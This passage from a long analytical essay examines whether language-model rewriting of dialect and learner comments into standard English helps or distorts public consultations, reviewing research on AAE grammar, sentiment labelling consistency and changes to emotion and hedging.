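If a few points of grammar cause most of the errors, a rewriter could correct those and leave the rest of the comment alone. Pan, Choi and colleagues provide some support for this in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*. They converted multiple-choice questions into several dialects and found that accuracy fell by up to 20%, with some grammatical rules lowering it much more than others.

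ReDial's results point to the opposite conclusion. Lin and colleagues used a program to insert AAE grammar into the standard questions. Scores generally fell further as more of it was inserted, but for most models the drop was much smaller than on the AAE questions that people had written. Some of the wording that best distinguished the human versions was not distinctively AAE grammar. For instance, where the standard question told the model to "encode" its answer, the AAE version might tell it to "wrap" the answer "up". The frequency of such wording correlated somewhat more strongly with GPT-4o's performance (−0.32) than a list of well-known AAE features did (−0.26).

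Spelling doesn't explain the fall either. Lin and colleagues added typing errors to the standard questions until the models gave their words a lower probability, on average, than the words in the AAE questions. The two larger models tested still did better on the misspelled questions than on the AAE ones, but the smallest, Phi-3 Mini, did worse.

A rewriter that corrects only spelling and grammar would therefore leave some of the difficulty, at least for a model like GPT-4o. One that also replaces phrases would remove more of it but would be more likely to change what the writer meant. I expect that trade-off to be milder for a short comment about buses than for a page of instructions for a planning problem.

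These models are old. The newest in the published version was a preview of OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers and lost only 2.6 points on the AAE questions (from 89.2% to 86.6%). Current models may lose even less, which would weaken the case for rewriting questions. But we could infer little about their prejudice from that, because Hofmann and colleagues found stronger prejudice in the models that processed AAE better.

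### When the label changes

Sentiment labelling is closer to what a consultation needs, since councils want to know who is pleased and who is angry. In July 2026, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested it on 17,479 tweets from a collection of posts by AAE speakers. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, translated each tweet into standard English and then back into AAE, and native speakers checked a sample. Six open-weight models labelled the original tweets and both translations as positive, negative or neutral.

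The basic measure is Dialect Group Invariance, or DGI. It is the share of tweets for which the model gives the AAE original and the standard version the same label:

DGI = Pr(label of AAE = label of standard).

A model that took no notice of dialect would score 1, provided that the translations were perfect. They aren't, so a lower score could also mean that the translation changed the sentiment. The paper therefore adds a conditional version, cDGI, which counts only the tweets whose label survived the round trip into standard English and back:

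cDGI = Pr(label of AAE = label of standard | label of AAE = label of back-translated AAE).

It also leaves out any tweet whose back-translation sounded unnatural to the native speakers. A stricter, two-way version of DGI requires all three labels to match.

| Model | DGI | Two-way DGI | cDGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | .849 | .844 | .866 |
| Phi-4 14B | .814 | .788 | .827 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | .795 | .749 | .815 |
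| Phi-3 Medium 14B | .780 | .761 | .792 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | .491 | .302 | .583 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .468 | .278 | .525 |

Between 15% and 53% of tweets got a different label in standard English. Among tweets with stable labels, the range was 13% to 48%. The paper concludes that faulty translation explains only a small part of the disagreement.

That conclusion is convincing for the first four models but not for the last two. Dividing the two-way figure by cDGI gives an estimate of how often a model gave both AAE versions the same label, though a rough one because cDGI covers a smaller set of tweets. For Gemma 3 the estimate is about 97%, so it changed 15% of its labels when the dialect changed and only about 3% when it didn't. For Llama 3.1 the estimate is about 53%. It changed its label for nearly half the tweets even when both versions were in AAE, so most of its 53%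 disagreement between dialects could be inconsistency. Counting only the tweets with matching AAE labels doesn't solve this, because an erratic model will sometimes give both AAE versions the same label by chance and then label the standard version differently.

Even the steadier models changed 15% to 22% of their labels between AAE and standard English, compared with roughly 3% to 8% between two AAE versions. At those rates, rewriting 800 dialect comments for a council might change the recorded sentiment of 120 to 176 of them.

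### Why a changed label is not yet a corrected one

DGI measures agreement, not which label is right, so it counts a corrected mistake and a new mistake the same way. Suppose a model labels "ain't nobody on the 14 but me, I love it" as negative, perhaps because of the "ain't", and labels the standard version as positive. Rewriting has corrected a mistake. But suppose a resident writes "the 14 be late, y'all real funny", and the rewriter produces "The 14 is late. You are very funny." If the model's label changes from negative to positive, rewriting has created a mistake.

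In an invented example, rewriting changes 120 labels, of which 70 go from wrong to right, 40 from right to wrong and 10 from one wrong label to another. The council then has 30 more correct labels than before. If 40 went from wrong to right and 70 from right to wrong, it would have 30 fewer, but DGI would be the same. Only someone who understands the original comments could supply the real figures.

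The totals can also mislead. If rewriting moves 60 comments from negative to positive and another 60 from positive to negative, the council's chart of public feeling will stay the same, even though the model now classifies 120 comments differently.

Two older studies treated the standard version's label as the true one. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used datasets in which annotators had too readily marked AAE tweets as offensive. The researchers had a language model translate these tweets into more standard English, then used the translations to correct the labels on the originals. A model trained on the corrected data was then given tweets as originally written. This is a more respectful use of translation than normalisation, because the rewritten text never replaces the tweet. But it relies on the translation being as rude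 as the original. If the translation tones down a real insult, the original loses the offensive label it deserved.

The other study, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023), tested programs meant to recognise machine-written text on English-test essays by people writing in a second language. On average, the programs wrongly labelled about 61% of the essays as machine-written. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the figure fell to about 12%.

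Rewriting greatly reduced the gap f(s) − f(r(d)) here, but it did not make the detectors more accurate. They classified the essays as machine-written when people had written them unaided, and as human-written only after a machine had helped. Similarly, a consultation model that scored learners' comments higher after polishing could be responding to the rewriter's vocabulary while still undervaluing what the learners had to say.

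### Whether rewriting removes the cues for prejudice

The best available guide to the effect on prejudice is the set of tweet pairs that Hofmann and colleagues used. People wrote the standard English versions, so the difference in how the models judged the two versions shows roughly how much a careful rewriter could reduce prejudice. A machine rewriter might not do as well.

Rewriting can remove every feature of AAE grammar and still leave signs of who wrote the comment. The resident might mention her church, her street or her mama. A council could check for these signs by training a simple program to predict, from the rewritten comments alone, which ones were originally in AAE. If the program did no better than chance, the downstream model would probably have little to react to either.

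A better-than-chance result would be harder to interpret. AAE speakers in a particular city may live along particular bus routes, and the program might have learned the route numbers. A fairer test would use pairs with the same content, r(s) and r(d), and have the program identify which began as dialect. Any success would then come from traces the rewriter left. But traces that a program built to find them can detect may not influence the downstream model, so the council would still have to compare that model's scores.

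### Testing it on consultation comments

None of these studies rewrote consultation comments and then measured the effect on their themes, scores or summaries. The question-answering results suggest that rewriting can narrow a gap caused by misreading, though it may not close it, and that it works more reliably when something checks the result against the original. We can only guess how far this applies to judgements about people's opinions.

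A council could run the missing test on its own replies. It would ask people who speak the dialect to label a sample of dialect comments and write a standard version of each. The downstream model would then process the original, the human version and the machine rewrites of both, giving all four results in the formula. The human labels would show which of the model's changes were corrections.

The sample needs to be fairly large, because only the comments whose labels change show whether rewriting helps. If rewriting changes the labels of 30 out of 200 dialect comments, correcting 20 and making 10 wrong, the evidence that it helps is weak, because 30 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. With 400 comments and a split of 40 to 20, the chance falls to a little over one in a hundred. A council that expects 800 dialect comments would therefore have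 to read about half of them to find out whether to rewrite the rest.

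## Dialect grammar and words that standard English cannot carry over directly

A rewriter that doesn't recognize a dialect form will usually still produce a fluent sentence, because the form resembles something in standard English. "Be" looks like a mistake for "is", and "done" like an unnecessary word. The table shows one wrong rewrite for each of four AAE forms, using invented comments.

| Form | As written | Wrong rewrite | Faithful rewrite | Effect of the wrong rewrite |
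|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | the 14 be late | The 14 is late. | The 14 is usually late. | Staff look for one late bus instead of a bad timetable. |
| Stressed "BIN" | the light at my stop BIN out | The light at my stop was out. | The light at my stop has been out for a long time and still is. | Staff assume that the light works again. |
| Completive "done" | they done moved my stop | They just moved my stop. | They have moved my stop. | Staff blame this month's changes, though the stop may have moved years ago. |
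| Negative concord | I ain't got no problem with the bus lane | I do have a problem with the bus lane. | I have no problem with the bus lane. | Staff count a supporter as an opponent. |

### What the four forms mean

If the resident had meant that the bus is late right now, she could have left out the verb and written "the 14 late", as in "She busy". A rewriter that changes "be" to "is" therefore gives her comment that meaning instead.

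In *Suite for Ebony and Phonics*, Rickford translates "He be runnin" as "He is usually running". "Usually" is probably the best single word, but it means most of the time, which habitual "be" does not. Suppose a resident uses habitual "be" to say that the buses on route 14 run late, and the comment is rewritten as "usually late". If the council's records show that 35% of those buses run late, an officer could dismiss the rewritten comment as an exaggeration, though the resident's original sentence is compatible with that figure.

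The capitals in "BIN" mark stress, which changes the meaning. Rickford spells two different sentences the same way, as "He bin runnin". The sentence means that he has been running if "bin" is unstressed, but with stress on "bin" it means that he has been running for a long time and still is.

The meaning of stressed "BIN" also depends on the verb, according to a rule of Rickford's reported in a message to a linguists' mailing list, *AAVE stressed BEEN interpretation*. With a state or an activity in progress, "BIN" means that it began long ago and continues, so a light that "BIN out" is still out. With a single action, "BIN" means that somebody completed the action long ago, so a person who "BIN did" her homework finished it long ago.

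Few residents will type the capitals, and the ordinary spelling "been" is easily read as standard English. Suppose a resident writes "we been told them about the ramp", meaning that the neighbours told the council long ago. A rewriter could easily produce "We have been told about the ramp". That reverses who told whom, and the summary would then credit the council with informing people it had ignored.

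"Done" marks an action as complete, and sometimes as thorough. The wrong rewrite in the table copies a real error from a police transcript of a 2015 jail call. In *Language and Linguistics on Trial*, Rickford and King compared the transcript with the recording and found that "They done tore that room up" had become "They just tore that room up". "Just" implies that the damage was recent, which the speaker had not claimed. The transcriber also turned "They done got it" into "They got it", which loses less of the meaning.

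"Done" also combines with "be". *Testifying While Black*, Jones and Kalbfeld's blog post about their research on court reporters, translates "I be done gone home when they be acting wild" as "I've usually already gone home when they act wild". A resident could use the same construction to give useful feedback on a bus timetable, writing "the 14 be done left when I get off work" to mean that the bus has usually gone by the time her shift ends. A rewriter that doesn't know the construction might offer "The 14 left when I got off work", which suggests that the bus left at the right time.

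In negative concord, the negatives reinforce one another instead of cancelling out. Jones and Kalbfeld's example is "Don't nobody never say nothing to them", which means that nobody ever says anything to them. The word order can still mislead a reader who understands the negatives. "Don't nobody use that crossing" looks like a command to keep off the crossing, but it means that nobody uses it. A council could therefore record a resident's evidence about demand as a safety warning.

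### How people misread these forms

Decades ago, Rickford tested how people understand stressed "BIN". He presented the sentence "She bin married" to 25 white and 25 African American people from various parts of the United States and asked whether the woman was still married. The sentence means that she is, and 23 of the African American respondents and 8 of the white respondents answered correctly. Guessing would have given about 12 correct answers in each group, which suggests that many of the white respondents misread the sentence, probably as "she has been married", rather than guessed.

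In *AAVE stressed BEEN interpretation* (Kuha, 2000), respondents read that one person had asked "Is she married?" and another had answered "She BIN married". The question left little room for doubt, since it was about whether she is married now, not when the wedding took place.

Kuha also asked the question in an English grammar class in Indiana, where almost all the students were white, after explaining stressed "BIN" in some detail. The students generally interpreted the form well, but 14 out of 40 still answered that the woman was no longer married. This was homework rather than a controlled experiment, and a language model may make better use of an explanation than a student does. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a line about "BIN" in the rewriter's prompt will solve the problem.

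For *Testifying While Black* (2019), Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues tested 27 court reporters in Philadelphia, about a third of the city's official pool. Nine AAE speakers from Philadelphia, Harlem and Jersey City recorded 83 sentences from real speech, which covered 13 features of the dialect. The reporters heard each sentence twice, followed by ten seconds of silence. They had to write down what they heard and then paraphrase it in "classroom English".

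Court reporters must be 95% accurate to be certified. On average, these reporters transcribed 82.9% of the words and 59.5% of the whole sentences correctly, and 31% of the time their transcriptions changed who, what, when or where. Only 33% of their paraphrases were correct. Jones and Kalbfeld's post also puts the failures at 77%, which is inconsistent with that figure, but either number means the reporters misunderstood most of what they heard.

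When the reporters paraphrased in classroom English, they were normalising by hand, so their error rates look worrying for a council, but they probably overstate the risk in a written consultation. The reporters were working from sound, and some of their mistakes came from accents. One reporter took "He a delivery man" to mean "He's a leery man", a mistake nobody would make with a typed comment. But some reporters wrote down every word correctly and still paraphrased the sentence wrongly, and a reader of typed comments can do the same.

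Some of the errors were in fluent standard English. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) describes one involving stressed "been". The speaker said, "That cop partner been got transferred", meaning that the transfer happened a good while before. A reporter wrote, "That cop partner, Ben, got transferred", mistaking "been" for a man's name.

Black reporters did not do significantly better than white ones overall, and they often made a point of saying they didn't speak like that. One white reporter understood stressed "been" every time. A council that wants somebody to write or check standard versions should therefore look for people who speak the dialect, and not assume that Black staff do.

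Judges also get AAE wrong. Jones and Kalbfeld describe an appeal in which the judge claimed that the tense of "he finna shoot me" was impossible to determine because a form of "to be" was missing. However, AAE speakers can drop "is" but not "was", so the sentence can only mean that he is about to shoot. By the same rule, "the ramp broken" means that the ramp is broken now. A rewriter that supplies "was" makes a current fault that needs repair look like a past one.

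### How language models rewrite them

In 2023, *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* tested how well models rewrite African American English (AAE) in standard English. The texts came from tweets, Reddit, hip-hop lyrics, interviews and focus groups. Four AAE speakers wrote standard versions that kept the meaning and tone as closely as they could. GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and a small model with extra training on the task also rewrote the texts. For 100 of the texts, the same four people rated the human and machine versions from 1 to 5 on meaning, tone, how human they sounded and how well they matched the intended variety of English. None of the four rated versions of a text they had rewritten.

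The machine versions scored below the human ones, and the gap was wider for meaning and tone than for sounding human or sounding standard, so the models were better at producing standard English than at working out what the AAE meant. The ratings for meaning and tone showed the same pattern in texts without offensive words, so the models' tendency to remove swear words does not by itself explain the lost meaning.

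In the researchers' own reading of the output, the models seemed to interpret habitual "be", "ain't" and double negation correctly, but had difficulty with "been" and with "it" where standard English has "there". None of the models got this use of "it" right. For "It used to be broken controllers", GPT-4 wrote "It used to be that controllers would break", but the speaker meant that there used to be broken controllers, not that controllers had a habit of breaking.

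They also misread words. One writer used "been wilding since a juvi" to mean since being a juvenile, but ChatGPT wrote "since my time in juvenile detention", which wrongly implies that the writer had been in custody. The small model left "he faded" unchanged. "Faded" here means high on drugs, but a rewriter may leave it alone because it is also a standard English word. Like GPT-4o's rephrased question about James and his cousin, these rewrites make sense on their own, so a reader can find the errors only by comparing them with the original.

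On this evidence, "the 14 be late" is one of the easier comments for a model, and "the light at my stop been out" is harder. But the evidence is limited because the researchers give examples without counting errors for each form, and because the models are more than three years old.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) tested a related skill, recognising dialect features. They gave two small models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, a definition and an example of a feature, then asked whether it appeared in each of 100 excerpts from recorded interviews with AAE speakers. Both models found every excerpt with habitual "be" and every one with multiple negation. This agrees with the 2023 findings, but it doesn't prove that the models never miss habitual "be", because at most 14 excerpts contained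 it and a single linguist decided which ones did.

The models also reported features that weren't there. With its reasoning mode off, Gemini was right only a third of the time when it reported multiple negation. With reasoning on, it was right nearly four times out of five, judging by its scores. False alarms matter if a council rewrites everybody's comments. Suppose a speaker of standard English writes "you can't say nobody uses the 14 at night", meaning that people do use it. A rewriter that mistook this for negative concord would produce "You can't say anybody uses the 14 at night", which is an argument for cutting the service.

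De Timmerman and colleagues did not test stressed "BIN" or "done". *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) covers "done", but it measures how often models use the form. The models rarely used it, even with subjects that human speakers use it with, which fits the small amount of AAE in the training data. Rare use is weak evidence that models misread "done", since people understand many forms they never use.

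Spotting a form on request is also easier than rewriting it. A model that can find habitual "be" when asked may still write "is" when told only to produce clear standard English. A council could check for this by testing its own rewriter on a few dozen sentences with known meanings, including several with "been" and "done".

### Other varieties of English

The same word can mean different things in different dialects. In the Sea Islands of South Carolina, where people speak Gullah, Rickford recorded "De mill bin to Bluffton dem time," which means that the mill was in Bluffton in those days. Gullah is a creole, a language that grew out of contact between speakers of several others, and its vocabulary is English. "Bin" marks the ordinary past in this sentence, so a rewriter that had learned only the AAE rule for stressed "BIN" might write that the mill is still in Bluffton.

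Rickford and King collect similar cases from courts and police stations. In an Australian inquiry, an Aboriginal witness referred to "a half moon shining", and a lawyer who knew there had been no half moon that night tried to discredit him. In the witness's variety of Aboriginal English, from north-east Arnhem Land, "half" means a small part. He had seen a crescent, which he drew when an interpreter asked him to. If a resident who spoke this variety wrote that half the clinic roof leaks, a rewriter would have no reason to change "half", and the council might budget for a much larger repair than the roof needs.

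In another Australian case, a witness spoke of "Charcoal Jack, properly his father". The official transcript had "probably his father", which made a definite statement sound uncertain. The error came partly from sound, since speakers of Aboriginal English may not distinguish "p" from "b". But a rewriter working on typed text could make the same change, because "properly" looks like a spelling mistake.

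The most serious error they describe happened in a British police interview with a witness who spoke Jamaican Creole. He said that when he heard the shots, "mi drap a groun", meaning "I fell to the ground". The transcript read "I drop the gun". An interpreter caught the mistake by checking the transcript against the recording, which would have been impossible if the police had kept only the transcript.

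English courts can provide interpreters for Jamaican Creole, but some lawyers, judges and police officers resist using them. According to the interpreter in that case, the usual excuse is "we can understand most of what is being said". A council that reads a sample of rewritten comments and finds them sensible could conclude the same, and would know just as little about what it had missed.

### What a longer sentence can keep

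Standard English can express all the meanings in the table, but it needs an adverb for habitual "be" and an extra clause for stressed "BIN". These meanings can be lost if the rewriter has a length limit or is told to be concise, since it may well cut "and still is" as unnecessary.

A rewrite can also preserve who a comment is about. AAE has an expression built on the N-word that refers to the speaker, much like "I". In 2023, GPT-4 rendered it as "someone", as if it referred to another person. In a consultation, that error would make a resident's account of their own experience read like a report about someone else. Replacing the expression with "I" corrects the reference but loses everything else the expression conveys.

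Attitude is harder to translate. Rickford and King mention a use of "come" that expresses indignation rather than movement. "They come telling me the 14 on time" means roughly "They had the nerve to tell me that the 14 is on time". "They came and told me" would be wrong because it describes movement and leaves out the indignation. "Had the nerve" is much closer, but it makes explicit a feeling the resident conveyed through grammar, and it may sound stronger or weaker than she intended.

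A longer rewrite doesn't help when the text is ambiguous. If a resident types "the light been out" with no other clue, the rewriter can't tell whether she would have stressed "been". Writing that it has been out "for a long time and still is" might add a meaning she didn't intend, while "has been out" lets readers assume that the light is working again. If she adds "since March", the meaning is clear. Otherwise only the resident knows what she meant, and a rewriter that has to produce one clean sentence will hide the ambiguity.

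A dialect and standard English sometimes categorize things differently. In the Aboriginal English case, "properly" distinguished a man's biological father from his father's brothers, whom speakers may also call "father". A rewriter can correctly replace "properly his father" with "his biological father". But when the same speaker calls one of the brothers "father", the rewriter has to choose between "father", which will mislead most readers, and "uncle", which changes the relationship the speaker described. No single word in standard English conveys that relationship, though the rewriter could explain it in a note.

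Grammar can carry a hint as well. The 2023 study cites research by Grieser, one of its authors, on how African Americans may use features of AAE to draw attention to race without mentioning it when they talk about issues that involve race. A resident could do this in a comment about which neighbourhoods lose their buses. If the rewriter changes only the grammar, the hint disappears. If it also adds "as a Black resident", it attributes to her a statement she chose not to make.

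## How rewriting changes intensity, emotion and hedging

People writing informally show how strongly they feel and how sure they are partly through features that have little to do with dialect. Swearing, capitals, repetition, lengthened words like "sooooo" and intensifiers such as "really" make a statement stronger. Hedges such as "I guess" and "kinda" make a statement weaker or less certain, while boosters such as "definitely" express certainty.

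Standard English can express all of this. But a rewriter that makes a comment standard may also make it formal, and formal writing uses few of these features. The examples here are invented.

| Feature | In the comment | A formal version | A standard version that keeps the force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing | this damn route | this route | this wretched route |
| Repetition | late again and again and again | repeatedly late | late again and again and again |
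| Capitals | it is NEVER on time | it is never on time | it is never, ever on time |
| Lengthened word | sooooo slow | slow | unbelievably slow |
| Intensifier | hella crowded | crowded | extremely crowded |
| "I guess" | i guess it helps | It helps. | I suppose it helps. |
| "Kinda" | kinda far | far | a bit far |

Hedges are the hardest of these to rewrite because they have several uses. A resident who writes "the plan's fine i guess" may be unsure about the plan or may be accepting it grudgingly. "The plan is fine" makes her sound like a supporter, and "I believe that the plan is fine" makes her sound like a firm one. "That crossing is kinda dangerous" could be a mild worry or a serious warning put politely.

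### An angry comment and a tentative one

Suppose one resident writes, "THREE full buses went past me this morning. THREE. im sooooo sick of this damn route". A formal rewriter might produce "Three full buses passed me this morning. I am dissatisfied with this route." Another resident writes, "i guess the new stop is kinda far for my nan? could just be her bad knee tho". The rewriter might turn this into "The new stop is too far away for my grandmother."

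If the downstream model scores comments for urgency out of five, it might give the original comment about full buses a five and the one about the grandmother a two, but give the rewritten versions a three and a four. Officers who start with the highest scores would then read about the grandmother first, although neither resident's opinion has changed.

A council that checked only the sentiment labels could miss the angry comment's loss of urgency, because the comment is labelled negative both before and after rewriting. The tentative comment's label might change from "unsure" to "against", which the council would see.

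### Eighty-six essays about self-driving cars

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares models' revisions of essays with the writers' own. It uses essays that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student argued for or against self-driving cars, received an expert's comments on the draft, and revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, using five instructions: general revision, minimal edits, grammar corrections, completing the essay from its first paragraph, and expanding it.

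The students rarely changed the frequency of any class of word by more than 5%. In general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and used 57% to 90% more adjectives. When told to make minimal edits, they still cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and used 40% to 87% more adjectives. Many of the pronouns they cut were in passages where students wrote about themselves.

Abdulhai and colleagues also counted emotional words, using a lexicon that lists the feelings people associate with each word. The students' revisions barely changed the counts. The models' general revisions raised positive words by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%. They describe this in the paper's introduction as roughly a doubling, which overstates the figures. Even so, an increase in both is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply make writing less emotional. The changes were larger when the models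 worked without the expert's comments.

The "minimal" results are less alarming than they sound, because the prompt limited the length of the rewrite but not the number of changes. According to the paper's appendix, it was to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count". On a scale where 0 means that two texts use the same words equally often, Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.48, while every model's "minimal" revisions averaged at least 0.57. The students' own revisions mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.3.

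The instruction to revise for grammar is closer to what a cautious council would use, but it also led to changes in meaning. One student argued that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, and concluded that "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku's grammar edit said that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the student's reason. It also made the conclusion firmer by dropping "perhaps", and made it conditional by adding that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. Abdulhai and colleagues say that models frequently changed conclusions, but they give only examples, not a count.

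The expert's comments may explain some of these changes, since they included advice on claims and evidence as well as wording. The researchers measured how far each revision moved an essay's meaning using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are closer together for similar texts. GPT-5 mini's grammar edits moved the essays by 0.042 with the comments but only 0.013 without them.

Without an expert's comments, GPT-5 mini moved the essays by 0.051 in a second embedding when correcting grammar and by 0.240 when making "minimal" edits. Gemini moved them by 0.039 and 0.347 respectively. A council's rewriter would have no expert's comments either, so this is good evidence for asking it to correct the grammar of a participant's comment rather than rewrite it. It isn't evidence that grammar correction is safe, because deleting one "perhaps" from an essay would barely change its embedding.

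### The trial with 100 people

In a separate trial, Abdulhai and colleagues studied writing with a model's help rather than the correction of finished text. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly assigned 45 to write without a model and 55 to write with GPT-4o mini available. Of those 55, 28 used it little or not at all to generate text, and the other 27 relied on it heavily.

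The share of essays that were neutral was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who had no model. This is a relative increase, so a share of 20% would become about 34%. The researchers randomised who could use the model but not who used it heavily. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write the essay, so the trial doesn't show that the model caused all of the extra neutrality. Another language model decided which essays were neutral.

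For consultations, this result matters most when residents draft their comments with a chatbot. It has little relevance when a council normalises a comment such as "im sooooo sick of this damn route", because that resident has already taken a side.

### Does rewriting flatten emotion or amplify it?

Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, looked at some of the same student essays and came closer to the opposite answer. They asked models to improve arguments from several collections and compared the texts before and after on 57 measures. Longer texts shrank by 5% to 37% on average, while very short argumentative texts grew by about 40%. Most consultation comments are short, so a model asked to improve them may also lengthen them, perhaps by adding arguments the resident never made.

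Their sentiment scores for English run from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). They expressed each change as

shift = (new score − old score) / |old score| × 100,

and counted anything within 20% as no real change. Llama 3.1 made 46% of the texts more negative and 27% more positive, and left 26% about the same. The average score fell from 0.13 to 0.11, and Huber and Niklaus conclude that the model moves texts towards a neutral tone.

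A council can't tell from that conclusion what would happen to an angry comment. The original texts were mildly positive on average, so becoming more neutral also meant becoming more negative. Angry texts would have shown which tendency was at work, because they would become calmer if rewriting made texts more neutral and angrier if it made them more negative. The very short German texts in the study were mostly neutral, and rewriting made them much more positive, which fits neither tendency.

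The formula also exaggerates small changes in nearly neutral texts. A change from 0.01 to 0.05 counts as a 400% shift, although few readers would notice the difference. This helps explain why the average shift was +629% when the median was −15%. The models in the study are also old now.

van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, provides evidence from newer models and more personal writing. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 300 stories that people had told about their own lives. When the prompt asked for an improved version, emotional words rose by 14% and contractions fell by 31%. In one story about a break-up, "I can't stop crying" became "I cannot stop crying". Both versions contain the same emotional word, but the rewritten one sounds more composed. The original also ran its clauses together as if the writer were overwhelmed, and GPT-5.4 divided them into tidy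 sentences.

The share of emotional words in a comment can rise even as the comment becomes calmer. Suppose a resident writes "i am so so so angry about this", and a rewriter produces "I am angry about this". The share of emotional words rises by 60%, from one in eight to one in five, even though the anger is weaker. Van Nuenen found that rewriting reduced the share of function words, such as "the" and "of", by about 8%, so a small part of the rise in emotional words could come from the removal of other words.

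It can't explain Abdulhai and colleagues' larger increases, so those models must have added emotional words or kept more of them than of other words. But a word count gives no extra weight to capitals or repeated "so"s. The dispute over whether rewriting flattens or amplifies emotion is therefore partly about what to count. Both could happen in an angry comment about buses, where the rewriter might add "frustrating" and "unacceptable" while removing what made the resident sound furious.

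Other research also gives mixed results. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that scientific writing from after ChatGPT's arrival had more anger-related words and fewer trust-related words than older writing, but the pattern did not reappear when a model paraphrased papers. In *DSIPA* (2026), a study of how to detect machine-written text, rewriting in a neutral tone changed the sentiment of human writing more than that of machine writing. A council that adds "use a neutral tone" to its prompt should therefore expect a noticeable effect on sentiment.

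When van Nuenen told the models to preserve the writer's voice and emotional tone, the overall change in style shrank by only about a third, and the rise in emotional words by only roughly half. Claude Sonnet still changed one writer's "purest form of happiness" to "quietly happy", in a passage longer and more literary than the original.

### Hedges and boosters before and after

In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) counted hedges and boosters in 504 research papers before and after Claude Opus 5 rewrote the papers in four styles, with instructions not to change the scientific content.

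| Version | Hedges per 1,000 words | Boosters per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| In the style of native speakers | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| In the style of non-native speakers | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Confident | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Cautious | 13.6 | 0.7 |

Rewriting in a native speaker's style, the closest of these to normalisation, increased the number of hedges. Some of that increase is due to the prompt, which asked for a wider range of expressions of certainty and doubt. Still, a rewriter can make English sound fluent without removing hedges.

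Other studies suggest that models often remove hedges or make claims sound more certain in other ways. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), most of the models tested tended to increase the certainty of the scientific and medical texts they rephrased. With medical texts, the certainty kept growing each time a model rephrased its own output. A council that has one model rewrite a comment and another summarise it could face a similar problem, since "might be too far" could become "is too far" in the rewrite and "residents cannot reach the stop" in the summary.

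Rewriting may be especially likely to remove conversational hedges. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) compared transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos with summarised versions. The summaries had far fewer conversational hedges. Formal hedges increased, but by less than the conversational ones fell. If the same pattern holds when English comments are rewritten, "kinda" and "i guess" are more likely to disappear than "it is possible that". However, summarising removes more than rewriting does, and Japanese hedges differ from English ones.

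Clinicians who correct machine-written notes also tend to add hedges. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that where clinicians replaced wording in a draft, they removed 6,990 hedges and added 10,381. The drafts may have sounded too certain, but clinicians also have professional reasons to write cautiously.

Models hedged less than people in two comparisons of text that the models wrote from scratch. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people trying to persuade somebody hedged about 40% more often than models. Jiang and Hyland (2025), in *Rhetorical distinctions*, found fewer hedges in ChatGPT's essays than in students', but also fewer boosters. A model's usual style may therefore be less tentative than a person's without being more emphatic. If so, rewriting in that style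 would weaken both of the residents' comments about the buses.

Hedging can also lower a writer's scores. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had six models review the rewritten papers, and all six scored the confident version higher more often than the cautious one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the cautious version higher for 6%, and the rest tied. It would have accepted 21% of the papers in only their confident version and 2.8% in only their cautious version. Adding hedges to confident papers lowered the scores from all three models the researchers tested this on.

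The cautious papers contained about nine times as many hedges as the originals, so a single "i guess" would probably have a smaller effect. But a comment is so short that one hedge can make up much of it. If a council asked a model to score how well residents argue, the comment about the grandmother might gain a point after the rewriter dropped "i guess" and the bad knee, because the rewritten version would claim more than the resident did.

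### What essays cannot show about dialect

Neither the student essays nor the research papers were in dialect, so we can't tell from them whether a rewriter distorts emotion and hedging more when it also has to interpret unfamiliar grammar. The closest evidence is the 2023 study of models rewriting AAE, in which people rated the models' versions below the human ones for both tone and meaning.

Van Nuenen's results give some reason to expect larger changes in dialect comments. Contractions fell most in transcripts of speech and least in stories that people had composed in a more formal style, so writing that resembles speech may change more when it is rewritten. Hedges in dialect may also be harder to recognise than contractions. Speakers of AAE and of some Southern varieties can say "they might could move the stop" to suggest tentatively that the move may be possible. A rewriter that treats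 "might could" as a mistake and keeps only "could" makes the suggestion firmer.

Learners present a different problem because they may sound more forceful than they intend. "You must put a light at this stop" could be a demand, or a polite request from someone who doesn't know how strong "must" sounds. Softening it to "please could you" would be right only if the writer meant it as a request. *AI and Metadiscourse* studied 240 texts by learners of English before and after ChatGPT revised them, and found that the changes varied across the kinds of words writers use to guide readers and show their attitude. The learners were not asked how strongly they had meant to speak, so the study does not show whether the revisions matched their intent.

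### Whether less heat gets a comment a fairer reading

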